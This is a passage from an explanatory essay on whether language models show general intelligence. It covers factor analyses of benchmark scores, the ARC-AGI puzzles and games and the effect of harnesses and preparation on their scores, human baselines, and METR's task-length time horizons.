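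This figure isn't directly comparable with Krakauer's 90%, because the two come from different methods. Applied to Ilić and Gignac's 12 tests, which had an average correlation of 0.73, Krakauer's method would give at least 75%. Ilić and Gignac got a lower figure because their statistical model assigned some of the shared variation to a second factor, for knowledge and reading. They had expected four separate abilities below the general factor, as in the theory of human abilities that Hendrycks and colleagues later used to score language models, but a statistical model with those four did not fit the data. However, they had no good test of fluid reasoning, since two of their three tests for it were mathematics problems.

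They call what they found "artificial general ability" and leave open whether it is intelligence or achievement, meaning mastery of what the models were trained on. Krakauer says they concluded that it is achievement. They didn't go that far, but they do mention reasons for thinking so, such as the need for new problems in any test of intelligence. Correlations can't settle this question either. If some schools teach every subject better than others, marks in history and chemistry will correlate across all the schools' pupils, even if the pupils are equally intelligent.

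*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found a similar pattern in the scores of 156 models on ten benchmarks, with a single factor explaining 75% of the variation. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023) instead found three factors, for comprehension, language modeling and reasoning, but it covered only 29 models. Its statistical model fitted the data poorly, which the paper attributed to the small sample.

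Most of these benchmarks consist of text questions about academic subjects or programming, so a factor that covers them might not extend to other kinds of test. Haznitrama and colleagues also gave ten models three tests adapted from clinical psychology, including Raven's matrices. Scores on the picture version of the matrices had almost no correlation (0.09) with the average on standard benchmarks, but with so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. The result is therefore very weak evidence against a general factor, though it is a reason to test more models on pictures.

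### How a factor can arise without a common cause

A population of people doesn't improve from one month to the next, but a population of models does. This matters because tests that have nothing to do with one another will correlate if newer models are better at all of them. Here are invented scores for eight models:

| Model | Year | Law | Algebra | Poetry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2023 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
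| B | 2023 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| C | 2023 | 20 | 40 | 20 |
| D | 2023 | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| E | 2026 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| F | 2026 | 80 | 60 | 60 |
| G | 2026 | 60 | 80 | 60 |
| H | 2026 | 60 | 60 | 80 |

In 2023, models A and B are better at law than C and D, but each pair has one model that is good at algebra and one that is bad at it, so a model's law score doesn't help predict its algebra score. The same is true of every pair of subjects in both years, so all the correlations within each year are exactly zero. When we combine the years, every correlation becomes 0.8. The largest eigenvalue is then 1 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.6, and the first component accounts for 2.6/3, or 87%, of the variance. Release date alone produces a factor nearly as strong as Krakauer's.

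Krakauer tests for this by fitting a straight line to each benchmark's scores over time and analyzing only how far each model is above or below it. In the invented table, this would reduce the share to 33%, the lowest possible with three tests. In the real data, it falls from 90% to 77%. Steady improvement over time therefore accounts for part of the factor, but most of it remains.

Training data could explain some of the rest. Developers train on much the same public web pages, so a developer that is better at removing junk from them may improve its model's law and biology together, even if the model handles the two subjects separately. Developers also know which benchmarks their customers look at. If a rich developer prepares its model for all five and a poor one for none, the five scores will correlate. Contamination has the same effect when one developer removes test questions from its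 training text and another doesn't.

### Whether the factor is only model size

Models released in the same month can also differ greatly in size, the number of weights in the network. In an Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) argues that the general factor is mainly a proxy for size. The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of puzzles such as working out dates and spotting sarcasm.

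Bigger models did better on every task, and the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. Kearns then fitted a curve for each task that predicts a model's score from its size, and compared how far models scored above or below the curves. The average correlation fell to 0.48. Size therefore explains part of the pattern, but the remaining correlation is about as high as the average correlation between tests taken by people.

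Kearns argues mainly by comparing two statistical models. In a standard factor analysis, one dominant factor explained 72% of the variation that the tasks had in common. Kearns's alternative lets a language model's size influence its abilities directly, and it rescales the scores so that differences near the guessing level and near 100% count for more. The dominant factor then split into three, which explained 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the single factor was an illusion caused by size.

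But Kearns also rescaled the scores without the size term and got almost the same three factors, at 41%, 37% and 14%, so the rescaling itself must have split the factor, not the size term. This is still a problem for the idea of a single factor, because the number of factors shouldn't depend on how researchers scale the scores.

Another of Kearns's results suggests that the factor reflects more than model size. For each of the 19 tasks, Kearns hid the scores of the best-performing fifth of the models and predicted them in three ways. Predictions from size alone had an average squared error of 3.56. Predictions from five components of the models' scores on the other 18 tasks had an error of 1.47 and were more accurate than those from size on every task. (Kearns's own method had an error of 1.16, but the improvement over the five components was not statistically significant.) If the components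 only measured size, they couldn't have predicted scores so much better than size did. They may still reflect something else that developers control, such as the amount and quality of their training text.

Even a perfect correlation between the common factor and model size wouldn't show that the factor doesn't reflect a general ability, because larger models could do better on every test for either of two reasons. A larger network might learn a better general procedure for solving problems that it uses on every test, or it might have room for more unrelated skills.

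### Whether reasoning models broke the factor up

Krakauer also asks whether the factor has changed over time. He divides 22 models into four groups by release date and repeats the calculation for each group on four tests (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval):

| Released | Models | Share of first component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
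| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

The share peaked at 92%, when companies were all building larger models in much the same way, and fell to 64% after reasoning models arrived. Krakauer calls this the rise and fall of the general factor. In the last group, a second component seems to separate models that are good at long chains of reasoning from those that are good at recalling knowledge.

The 64% comes from only four models, which Krakauer warns is too few to confirm a second factor. It is also too few to confirm a first. When he shuffled the scores of the seven models in the previous group, the first component had a share of 64% or more in one shuffled table in twenty. With four models, chance would produce shares that large even more often.

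Krakauer has better evidence for a smaller decline. When he adds GPQA Diamond as a fifth test, the first component's share of the variance falls from 92% in the second group to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. He thinks this happened because laboratories began to specialize, for instance in programming. The share could also have fallen because the models in the later group were closer together in overall ability. Suppose every score is the sum of a general ability and something specific to the test, and the standard deviation of general ability is twice that of the specific part. The tests then correlate at 0.8, and the first component of five tests has a share of 84%. If we choose models whose general ability has half that standard deviation, the correlations drop to 0.5 and the share to 60%, although the abilities are related in the same way as before. Krakauer's second group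 covers a wide range of ability, since it includes both GPT-4 and Llama 2 70B Chat, the weakest model in the five-test sample.

Krakauer also subtracts the first component from every model's scores and looks for specialization in what is left. Seven of the ten pairs of tests then correlate negatively, and the average across all ten is −0.24. He takes this to mean that progress on one ability comes at the expense of another, but most of the effect is arithmetic. A student who is above her own average in some subjects must be below it in others. Krakauer's five tests have nearly equal weights in the first component, so subtracting it is almost the same as subtracting each model's average score. With five equally variable tests, subtracting the average makes the mean correlation −1/(5 − 1) = −0.25, whether or not there are any trade-offs.

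The pattern in the residuals is more informative, because arithmetic doesn't determine which pairs of tests correlate positively. MATH and GPQA Diamond still do (0.59), as do GSM8K and HumanEval (0.53). This fits a distinction between hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work, though the data cover just 19 models.

A strong general factor also doesn't mean the models are highly intelligent. The share was highest among the models of 2023 and early 2024, which were far weaker than today's. Ilić and Gignac make the same point about people, since *g* appears among low scorers as well as high scorers. In Spearman's sense, a group of mediocre models can show as much general intelligence as a group of brilliant ones. The factor therefore can't show whether any particular model has reached the human level, which is what most people who argue about AGI want to know.

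### Predicting scores on new tasks

Another way to judge these methods is by what they can predict. In 2024, Yangjun Ruan and colleagues reduced the benchmark scores of 77 models to three components, the first of which explained about 80% of the variation. According to Kearns, they used the weaker models to work out how the components related to performance on more complex tasks. They then predicted the stronger models' performance more accurately than when they used the models' size or the computing power used to train them.

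Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. It chooses the values that best reproduce the known scores with this formula:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. If the slope is 0.1, a model 20 points more capable should score about 88%. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks, because models that take several connect the easy benchmarks to the hard ones. The index can therefore compare a model from 2023 with one from 2026, even if the 2023 model's benchmarks are now saturated.

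The index assumes that one dimension is enough, so it can't be evidence that there is only one. In 2025, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI looked for variation in the scores that a single dimension doesn't explain. He found a second component on which Anthropic's Claude models stood out, because they were better at agentic tasks, and worse at vision and mathematics, than their overall level would suggest. If both groups of abilities depended entirely on one shared capacity, a company's models couldn't be ahead on one and behind on the other.

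ADeLe, a method that Lexin Zhou and colleagues published in *Nature* in 2026, uses 18 dimensions instead of one. Each dimension is an ability, such as attention, reasoning or knowledge of a field, and ADeLe rates every task from 0 to 5 on how much of that ability it demands, according to Microsoft's *ADeLe*. For example, an olympiad proof needs much more quantitative reasoning than a simple sum. The full set has 16,108 rated questions from 20 benchmarks, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

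To measure a model's ability, the researchers look at how its success rate falls as tasks demand more of that ability. The model's score is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. If a model solves most logical reasoning tasks at level 3 and few at level 4, its score for logical reasoning is between 3 and 4. Unlike factor analysis, which can only describe a group of models, this method can describe a single model, because the task ratings don't depend on how other models did.

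The researchers compared the profiles of 15 models with the demands of new tasks. For models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B, they predicted success or failure correctly about 88% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret without a baseline, because if a model solves 80% of the tasks, always predicting success will be right 80% of the time. But Microsoft reports that the method did better than traditional ones, and one co-author writes in *Recent progress on the science of evaluations* that it works for tasks outside the range used to build the profiles.

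ADeLe could also help settle how many dimensions are needed to describe models' abilities. Its 18 abilities come from the researchers' rating scales, so scores on some of them may be correlated. Researchers could predict models' performance on the same new tasks separately from the full profile and from a single overall score. If the single score predicted performance just as well, a general factor would be enough for prediction. The profiles suggest it wouldn't be, since newer models usually do better than older ones but not on every ability. Knowledge scores depend heavily on a model's size and training, while reasoning models are clearly ahead on logic and abstraction.

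### What would point to a shared mechanism

None of these studies can show that one mechanism produces the factor, because they compare finished models that differ in many ways. Researchers could test for such a mechanism by training thirty identical copies of one model on mathematics, each for a different length of time, and then testing them all on private questions about contract law, Swahili and chess. If the copies that improved most at mathematics also improved most at the other subjects, some mechanism must connect the abilities. If only the mathematics scores changed, the general factor in the public data probably comes from developers who improve many abilities together.

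Researchers could also look inside a model, as Kearns suggests, by intervening on the circuits linked to particular abilities. If disabling one small part of a network lowered scores on every kind of reasoning test, while disabling other parts of the same size affected only one or two, the first part would be a candidate for the shared mechanism. Researchers would have to rule out parts that only process the question's text, because disabling those would lower every score even if the tests shared no reasoning mechanism.

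Some evidence suggests that abilities are connected. Reasoning models practice largely on mathematics and programming, but according to Microsoft's ADeLe study, they also do better at social inference and at understanding what a user wants. A shared mechanism would explain why the gains spread. But the models in the study may differ in their data and in other stages of training, so the practice in mathematics and programming may not have caused the gains. Andrew Ng describes piecemeal training, which developers wouldn't need if practice in one area improved all the others. This suggests that the connection is limited.

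## Whether models can learn unfamiliar tasks as efficiently as people

If practice in one area improves performance in others only to a limited extent, developers can't prepare a model for every task, and it has to learn some when it first encounters them. This section uses "general intelligence" in Chollet's sense of efficiency at learning new tasks. His ARC-AGI benchmarks are the best-known tests of this ability. In March 2026 the best model scored 0.5% on the newest version, and in November another model scored 100%. The two scores come from different harnesses, so part of the rise is not due to the models.

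### Grid puzzles with a hidden rule

Versions 1 (2019) and 2 (2025) of the ARC-AGI benchmark consist of puzzles on grids of colored cells (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, *ARC Prize 2025*, 2026). Each puzzle usually shows about three pairs of grids. In every pair, the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must work out the rule and gets two attempts at applying it to a new grid.

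A simple puzzle might show green outlines on a black background, some of which turn yellow inside. The first pair fits the rule "fill in the large shapes", but in the second pair a large square stays empty while a small crooked shape turns yellow. The square has a gap in its outline and the crooked shape doesn't, so the rule is to fill in closed shapes. Working this out requires knowing what "inside" means, which children learn before about age four, but no facts or language. Each puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answers to old ones shouldn't help.

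Version 2 uses rules with several steps, and people take about five minutes per puzzle, compared with 30 seconds for version 1. Models have now nearly solved both versions. GPT-4o scored 5% on version 1 in 2024. That December, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computation, according to Chollet, whom Willison quotes. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on version 1 and 95.8% on version 2, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

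A correct grid doesn't prove that a model has fully understood the rule. *PotARCin* (2026) also tested models on five other tasks for each version 1 puzzle, such as stating the rule, making a new example and applying the rule in reverse. GPT-5.4, on a low reasoning setting, produced the right grid for 84% of the puzzles but passed all five other tests for only 47%. Part of this drop comes from combining five tests, since a model that passes each one 85% of the time will pass all five only 44% of the time if its errors are unrelated. But GPT-5.4 also failed to state the rule for about a quarter of the puzzles, whereas a person who can solve a puzzle by filling in closed shapes can normally say that this is the rule.

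### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small video games, or environments. The screen is a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colors. The player can use up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nothing happens between moves. According to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games use no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should win, but not how the game works or what counts as winning.

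In the game cd82, for example, the player sees a container and a pattern in the top left corner. One key rotates the container and another pours paint. The player has to discover what both keys do, realize that the pattern is a target, and turn the container so that the paint reproduces it. Eight of the 11 people who tried the game finished all six levels.

Claude Opus 4.7 scored zero on one ARC-AGI-3 game. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, the model had seen what both keys did by its sixth move but never combined the two facts into a plan. In another game, ka59, it finished the first level in 37 moves while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. It kept that belief on the second level, which required pushing objects and matching shapes, and got stuck. GPT-5.5 often mistook a new game for an old one, such as Breakout or Tetris. Both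 models could observe what a move did, but they were bad at using those observations to figure out how the game worked.

### How the score works

The score depends on how many levels a model finishes and how many moves it needs compared with people. For each level *l*, *h* is the human baseline and *a* is the number of moves the model took:

S_l = min(1.15, (h_l / a_l)²)

A model that takes twice as many moves as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. (The formula printed in *ARC-AGI-3* squares the 1.15 as well, but the text gives the maximum as 115%.) Later levels count for more. In a game with *n* levels of which the model finishes the first *k*, its score is:

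E = min( Σ_{l≤k} l / Σ_{l≤n} l , Σ_{l≤k} l·S_l / Σ_{l≤n} l )

Suppose a game has five levels, weighted 1 to 5. A model matches the human baseline on the first three, takes twice as many moves on the fourth and never finishes the fifth. Its score is (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25)/15, or 47%. Because the model didn't finish the last level, the first term of the formula limits its score to 10/15, or 67%, however few moves it takes. The overall score is the average across games.

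A low total can therefore have different causes. A model scores 25% if it finishes every game with twice as many moves as people, or if it matches people on a quarter of the games and makes no progress on the rest. Only moves in the game count. As *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out, a model can reason for any length of time between moves without losing points.

### What people scored

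ARC Prize says that people can solve 100% of the games in ARC-AGI-3, in the sense that at least two people finished each one. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study in which 458 members of the public played games they had never seen, in 90-minute sessions at a testing center in San Francisco. Most games had about ten players, and ARC Prize dropped any game that fewer than two people finished. The remaining games are all possible for people to finish, but a typical person may not be able to finish every one. If only one person in five can finish a game, the chance that at least two out of ten players do so is 62%.

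ARC Prize published human results for the 25 public games, which it considers easier than the private ones. In total, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished the game r11l, but only two of 14 finished bp35. OpenAI estimates from the same records that the average tester would score 48% by the official formula. OpenAI has an interest in a low human score, but its estimate is plausible because people who don't finish a game still get credit for the levels they complete.

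People might have done better with a stronger reason to persist. They received about $130 for the session and only $5 more for each game they finished. The median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes, although players had at least 20 minutes. The LessWrong post *ARC AGI 2 human baseline surpassed updated* makes a similar criticism of the study for version 2. It puts the average person's score at about 53%, rather than the 100% shown on the leaderboard. In both studies, players could earn more by abandoning a hard task and trying another.

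The human baseline in the scoring formula is also the median number of moves among only the people who completed the level, so it isn't an average person's result. On the last level of the game sp80, the baseline comes from just two of 12 players. *momom2's shortform* calls the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the researchers chose their measure to get the result they wanted. This is a fair criticism of the 100%, but even 48% was about a hundred times the best model's score that spring.

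### From less than 1% to 100%

ARC Prize now uses two harnesses. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model decides what to write down for later. The Provider Adapter uses a company's own features for managing the model's memory. These are the main results:

| Date in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
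| Spring | GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard harness scores for the last three models come from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. ARC Prize's results table gives the higher figure for each model without stating the harness, but the 97.7% for Fable 5.2 must come from the adapter if its standard score was 81.2%. The table also lists 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon, almost certainly from the adapter too.

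When Astra came out, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that its own coverage made this mistake. With the same harness, scores rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, which is still a very large increase. The models' ranking also depends on the harness, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 with the standard one but loses to it with the adapter.

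### Why the harness matters so much

The Standard harness discards a model's private reasoning after every move. The model can still see earlier screens, its past moves and its visible replies, but not the reasoning behind them. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders report that the harness also deletes the oldest part of the history when it exceeds 175,000 characters. One screen has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model can look back at no more than 42 screens, and a single level can take people about 50 moves.

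The adapter keeps the model's private reasoning. When the history gets too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, a step OpenAI calls compaction. On the public games, these two settings raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the text it wrote to a sixth. The model was the same, so the lower score partly reflected a memory problem created by the harness.

Astra's results suggest that compaction accounts for much of the difference. With the adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning effort set to "none", which should leave little private reasoning to keep. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% on "none" but only 17.5% on the higher "low" setting, possibly because on "none" the model does more of its thinking in its visible replies, which the Standard harness keeps. ARC Prize turned both features on together, so its results can't separate their effects.

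OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings its customers use, because otherwise they measure a system that nobody runs. ARC Prize keeps the Standard harness because it allows a fair comparison between companies. It also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games with this minimal interface. *ARC-AGI-3* shows why ARC Prize distrusts special software. A harness that researchers at Duke University had built around three public games raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game, but left it at 0% on the game bp35. The strategy didn't carry over to bp35, so the high score alone doesn't show general ability.

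This objection is much weaker against the adapter, which contains no advice about games and works the same way on any long task. The adapter also makes a better comparison with people, because someone who forgot every thought after each key press and had only short notes to go on would probably play badly too. But the Standard harness does test whether a model leaves itself thorough notes, a skill that is useful wherever an agent's built-in memory runs out. Its instructions include the sentence "Your entire reply will be carried to the next turn," and a model that is good at adapting should conclude from this that it needs such notes. Astra did this much better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

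People had a different advantage, since they saw colored pictures while the models in OpenAI's tests received each screen as text. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* argues that perception, not planning, determines performance on the benchmark. ARC Prize disagrees and cites the 97.1% result as proof that models can read the screens well enough. That result shows that a model can do well with text, but the harness let the model process the screens with its own code, so text could still be a disadvantage.

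### Fewer moves at a higher price

With the adapter and its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels. On average, it used 51.7% fewer moves. The baseline leaves out everyone who failed a level, so Astra was more efficient than a typical successful player.

The comparison somewhat favors the model. For a person, pressing a key to see what happens is quicker than thinking hard about what might happen, and participants earned money for finishing games, not for using fewer moves. A model can reason at length before each move. If the test had measured thinking as well as moves, the gap might have been smaller or reversed.

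Astra was also much more expensive than people. At the same setting, its run cost $17,332, or about $315 for each of the 55 games. ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per attempt. If they finish 42% of their attempts, that is about $35 per finished game, including the $5 bonus, so Astra cost roughly nine times as much. The comparison is rough because people would finish fewer of the harder games in Astra's test.

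Using less memory didn't save money either. Astra's best run with the Standard harness cost $26,098, about 50% more than the adapter run, because the model had to work out the game repeatedly. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists a coding agent that scored 99.0% on the 25 public games in July for only $400, or $16 a game. But teams report these scores themselves, and they can design their harnesses with the public games in mind.

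### Why ARC Prize doesn't call it AGI

ARC Prize defines AGI as a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It considers Astra's result a major milestone but says the games cover only a small part of that definition. The games have fixed goals and completely predictable rules, unlike most real work. A shop manager who changes the window display, for example, may never find out whether it brought in more customers, let alone what would have happened with a different display. Mike Knoop, who cofounded ARC Prize with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet". Chollet said that progress had been twice as fast as he expected.

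When ARC Prize published its human study, it wrote that AGI did not yet exist and presented the data as proof. That was a reasonable use of the benchmark, since a system that can't learn simple games can't learn every human skill. Models have since caught up on these games, so ARC Prize now needs other evidence of the gap between models and people. According to Faisal, ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a model to create new ideas as well as apply known ones.

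### The ARC Prize 2026 competition

ARC Prize also runs a yearly competition with much tighter limits. Teams have to publish their solutions, and their systems run without internet access on limited hardware, so they can't use Astra or Claude. For version 2, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Competition* set a target of 85% on private puzzles. The 2025 winner reached 24%.

On December 4, 2026, ARC Prize announced the results. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, won the version 2 contest with 91.25%, and three other teams passed 85%. Tufa Labs won the version 3 contest with 72.56%, but the contest's $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. These teams built their own harnesses, so their scores aren't comparable with either column of the table above.

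*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes one of the leading systems. The system uses Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an openly available Chinese model that Frieder compressed to fit on a single graphics card. In each game, it tests its ideas by trying a few moves at a time. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and useful code in files, which it rereads when its memory fills up. The system scored 75.56 on the public ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard in nine hours. Frieder attributes the score to a combination of many design choices.

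### Whether preparation explains the jump

A score on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence of general learning ability only if the developer didn't train the model for such games. ARC Prize keeps 110 of the 135 games private and deliberately made them different from the public ones, so a model can't have memorized them all. But a developer could write thousands of similar games, or have a model write them, and train on those, which *ARC-AGI-3* calls domain-specific overfitting.

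ARC Prize believes that something like it happened with the earlier versions, whether or not developers intended it. While solving a puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think called 3 green and 6 magenta. ARC-AGI uses those colors for those numbers, but the instructions hadn't mentioned colors or the name of the test. The model must have learned the color code from ARC material in its training data. This doesn't show how much the material helped, since a model could know the code and still have to work out each puzzle's rule.

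The competition shows that preparation can raise scores substantially. The entrants designed their systems for these games, and one of Frieder's submissions for version 3 also used weights trained by reinforcement learning on the agent's own attempts, though not on the test games. With a much weaker model than Astra, this approach got scores in the seventies. Specific training could therefore explain a score like Astra's 62.7%. OpenAI had also studied the public games closely by late July, five weeks before it released Astra, though this does not show that it trained Astra for them.

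Other evidence points to a more general improvement. Three companies passed 97% within about two months of each other, and their models were also making rapid progress in research mathematics, which practice on small games would not explain. Changing the harness alone tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games, so part of the jump can be explained without any change in training. A model can also do well on the old puzzles without doing well on the games. ARC Prize's table, which doesn't name the harness, lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 81.7% on version 2 but only 2.55% on version 3. The games therefore require something that the puzzles don't, though the stronger companies' models could have gained it from either general training or practice on games.

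In the spring, ARC Prize argued in *ARC-AGI-3* that models reason well only in fields where developers have given them plenty of knowledge and a way to check answers, and that they remain tied to training on specific tasks. This theory implies that Astra had a lot of practice on similar games. If it had little, the theory is wrong, or at least out of date. OpenAI could settle much of this by disclosing how many such games it used in training. Otherwise, the best test is to score models on a new kind of task in the first weeks after its release, before anyone has had time to prepare for it.

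### Efficient at the test or efficient in training

Preparation matters because Chollet's definition counts what a system already knew as well as what it learned during the test. ARC Prize's measure covers only the second, the number of moves in the game. Using the simplified formula given earlier, S × G / (P + E), suppose a person and a model both finish a game, so that S is 1 for each, and that G is 0.5. The other values are invented:

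| | Prior knowledge (P) | Experience in the game (E) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.25 |
| Model trained on many similar games | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.59 |
| Model without such training | 0.30 | 0.05 | 1.43 |

Both models need half as much experience in the game as the person, but one comes out as less than half as intelligent as the person and the other as slightly more intelligent. Astra used half as many moves, which is compatible with either result.

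Some researchers instead try to learn from as little data as possible. Mithil Vakde trained a small network from scratch on only about 1,000 ARC puzzles, with the test answers hidden, in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Vakde reports in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that it solved 44% of the public test puzzles in version 1, but only 7% in version 2. An even smaller system by Isaac Liao and Albert Gu trains from scratch on each puzzle, with no other data, and solves 20% of version 1. The 2025 competition winner, which reached 24% on version 2, relied heavily on artificially generated training data, according to Chollet and colleagues.

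These small systems are in one way closer to Chollet's ideal than Astra is, because they achieve a lot with few resources. But they only work on ARC puzzles, and even there they are far behind the large models. People also bring prior experience to the test. An adult taking it has spent decades handling objects and may have played hundreds of video games, and nobody has a good way to measure that experience on the same scale as a model's training data.

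Which kind of efficiency matters depends on the purpose. A company that wants an agent to learn its unusual booking software cares how many mistakes the agent makes while learning, and the developer bears the cost of the original training. By this measure, the 2026 results are very good, at least where the software behaves predictably. But efficiency in training matters more for work that is unlike anything in the training data, such as a craft that people teach only by demonstration, because developers don't have thousands of practice examples to make up for slow learning.

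## How models perform on long and open-ended work

Paid work can take days and often involves deciding what a good result would look like, whereas the ARC-AGI games have a fixed goal and usually take people only minutes each. In this section, "general intelligence" means breadth of ability, so the question is whether models' abilities extend to such work. The answer also affects whether models meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, which is based on economically valuable work.

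### METR's time horizon

METR, a research nonprofit, measures the length of the tasks that models can complete. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR then has a model attempt each task six times and checks the results automatically, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

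METR then fits a curve to each model's results. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the original version like this:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂(t)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task and p is the model's chance of completing it. The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A more capable model has a higher α, and β sets how much the odds drop each time the task doubles in length. The model's 50% time horizon is the value of t at which p is one half.

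In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that by November 2026 public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, more than three working days, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They estimate that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing tenfold a year. Cotra writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that horizons doubled a little less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. In January 2026, she predicted a 24-hour horizon for the end of the year, and by March she thought her forecasts for software were much too low.

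The horizon measures tasks by how long they take people, not by how long a model can keep running. Models usually work several times faster than people, so a two-hour task may take a model well under an hour. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

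Models that complete long tasks must keep track of a plan and correct their mistakes along the way, which supports the view of Chen and colleagues that models already have general intelligence. Kinniment and colleagues found that models usually match or beat skilled people on METR's coding and optimization tasks.

### Why the horizon is shorter at 80% reliability

METR also publishes an 80% horizon because few employers would accept work that fails half the time. GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes at a 50% success rate and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of forum posts.

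The formula shows where the difference comes from. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Going from 137 minutes to 25 means halving the task's length about two and a half times, so each halving must multiply GPT-5's odds by about 1.76 (β is about 0.57). Extending the same curve gives these horizons:

| Chance of success | Odds | GPT-5's horizon |
|---|---|---|
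| 50% | 1 to 1 | 2 h 17 min |
| 80% | 4 to 1 | 25 min |
| 90% | 9 to 1 | 9 min |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 30 seconds |

METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon. To measure one, it would need many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* calls the 80% horizon more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding how much work an agent can do without review. But an agent still fails about one in five tasks at the 80% horizon, which is far too many for work such as payroll.

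A model's repeated attempts at the same task tend to have the same result, so a 50% success rate on the curve doesn't mean the model has a 50% chance on each task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance, three attempts would produce at least one success 87.5% of the time, but six attempts did so on only about two-thirds of these tasks. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 models. In 83% of cases, a model's repeated attempts at a task all succeeded or all failed, while independent attempts would have agreed only about 60% of the time.

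A 50% horizon therefore mostly reflects a mix of tasks that a model can do and tasks that it can't. This is another form of the unevenness that Mitchell describes, and running the model again doesn't remove it.

### How much the horizon tells us

The estimates are imprecise, especially for the best models. METR first estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes (METR, 2026). A larger set of tasks narrowed the interval to 2.7–10.4 hours, according to Metavert. The later estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra explains that the set had few very long tasks and that the model had nearly saturated it. METR later judged estimates above 16 hours on this set unreliable, which is one reason the November update used harder tasks.

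The results also depend on METR's estimates and statistical model. For 29% of the tasks in the older set, METR had no usable human completion times and relied on experts' estimates. METR (2026) reports that correcting a mistake in its statistical model cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%. This is small compared with a doubling every few months, but it could reverse the ranking of two models with similar horizons.

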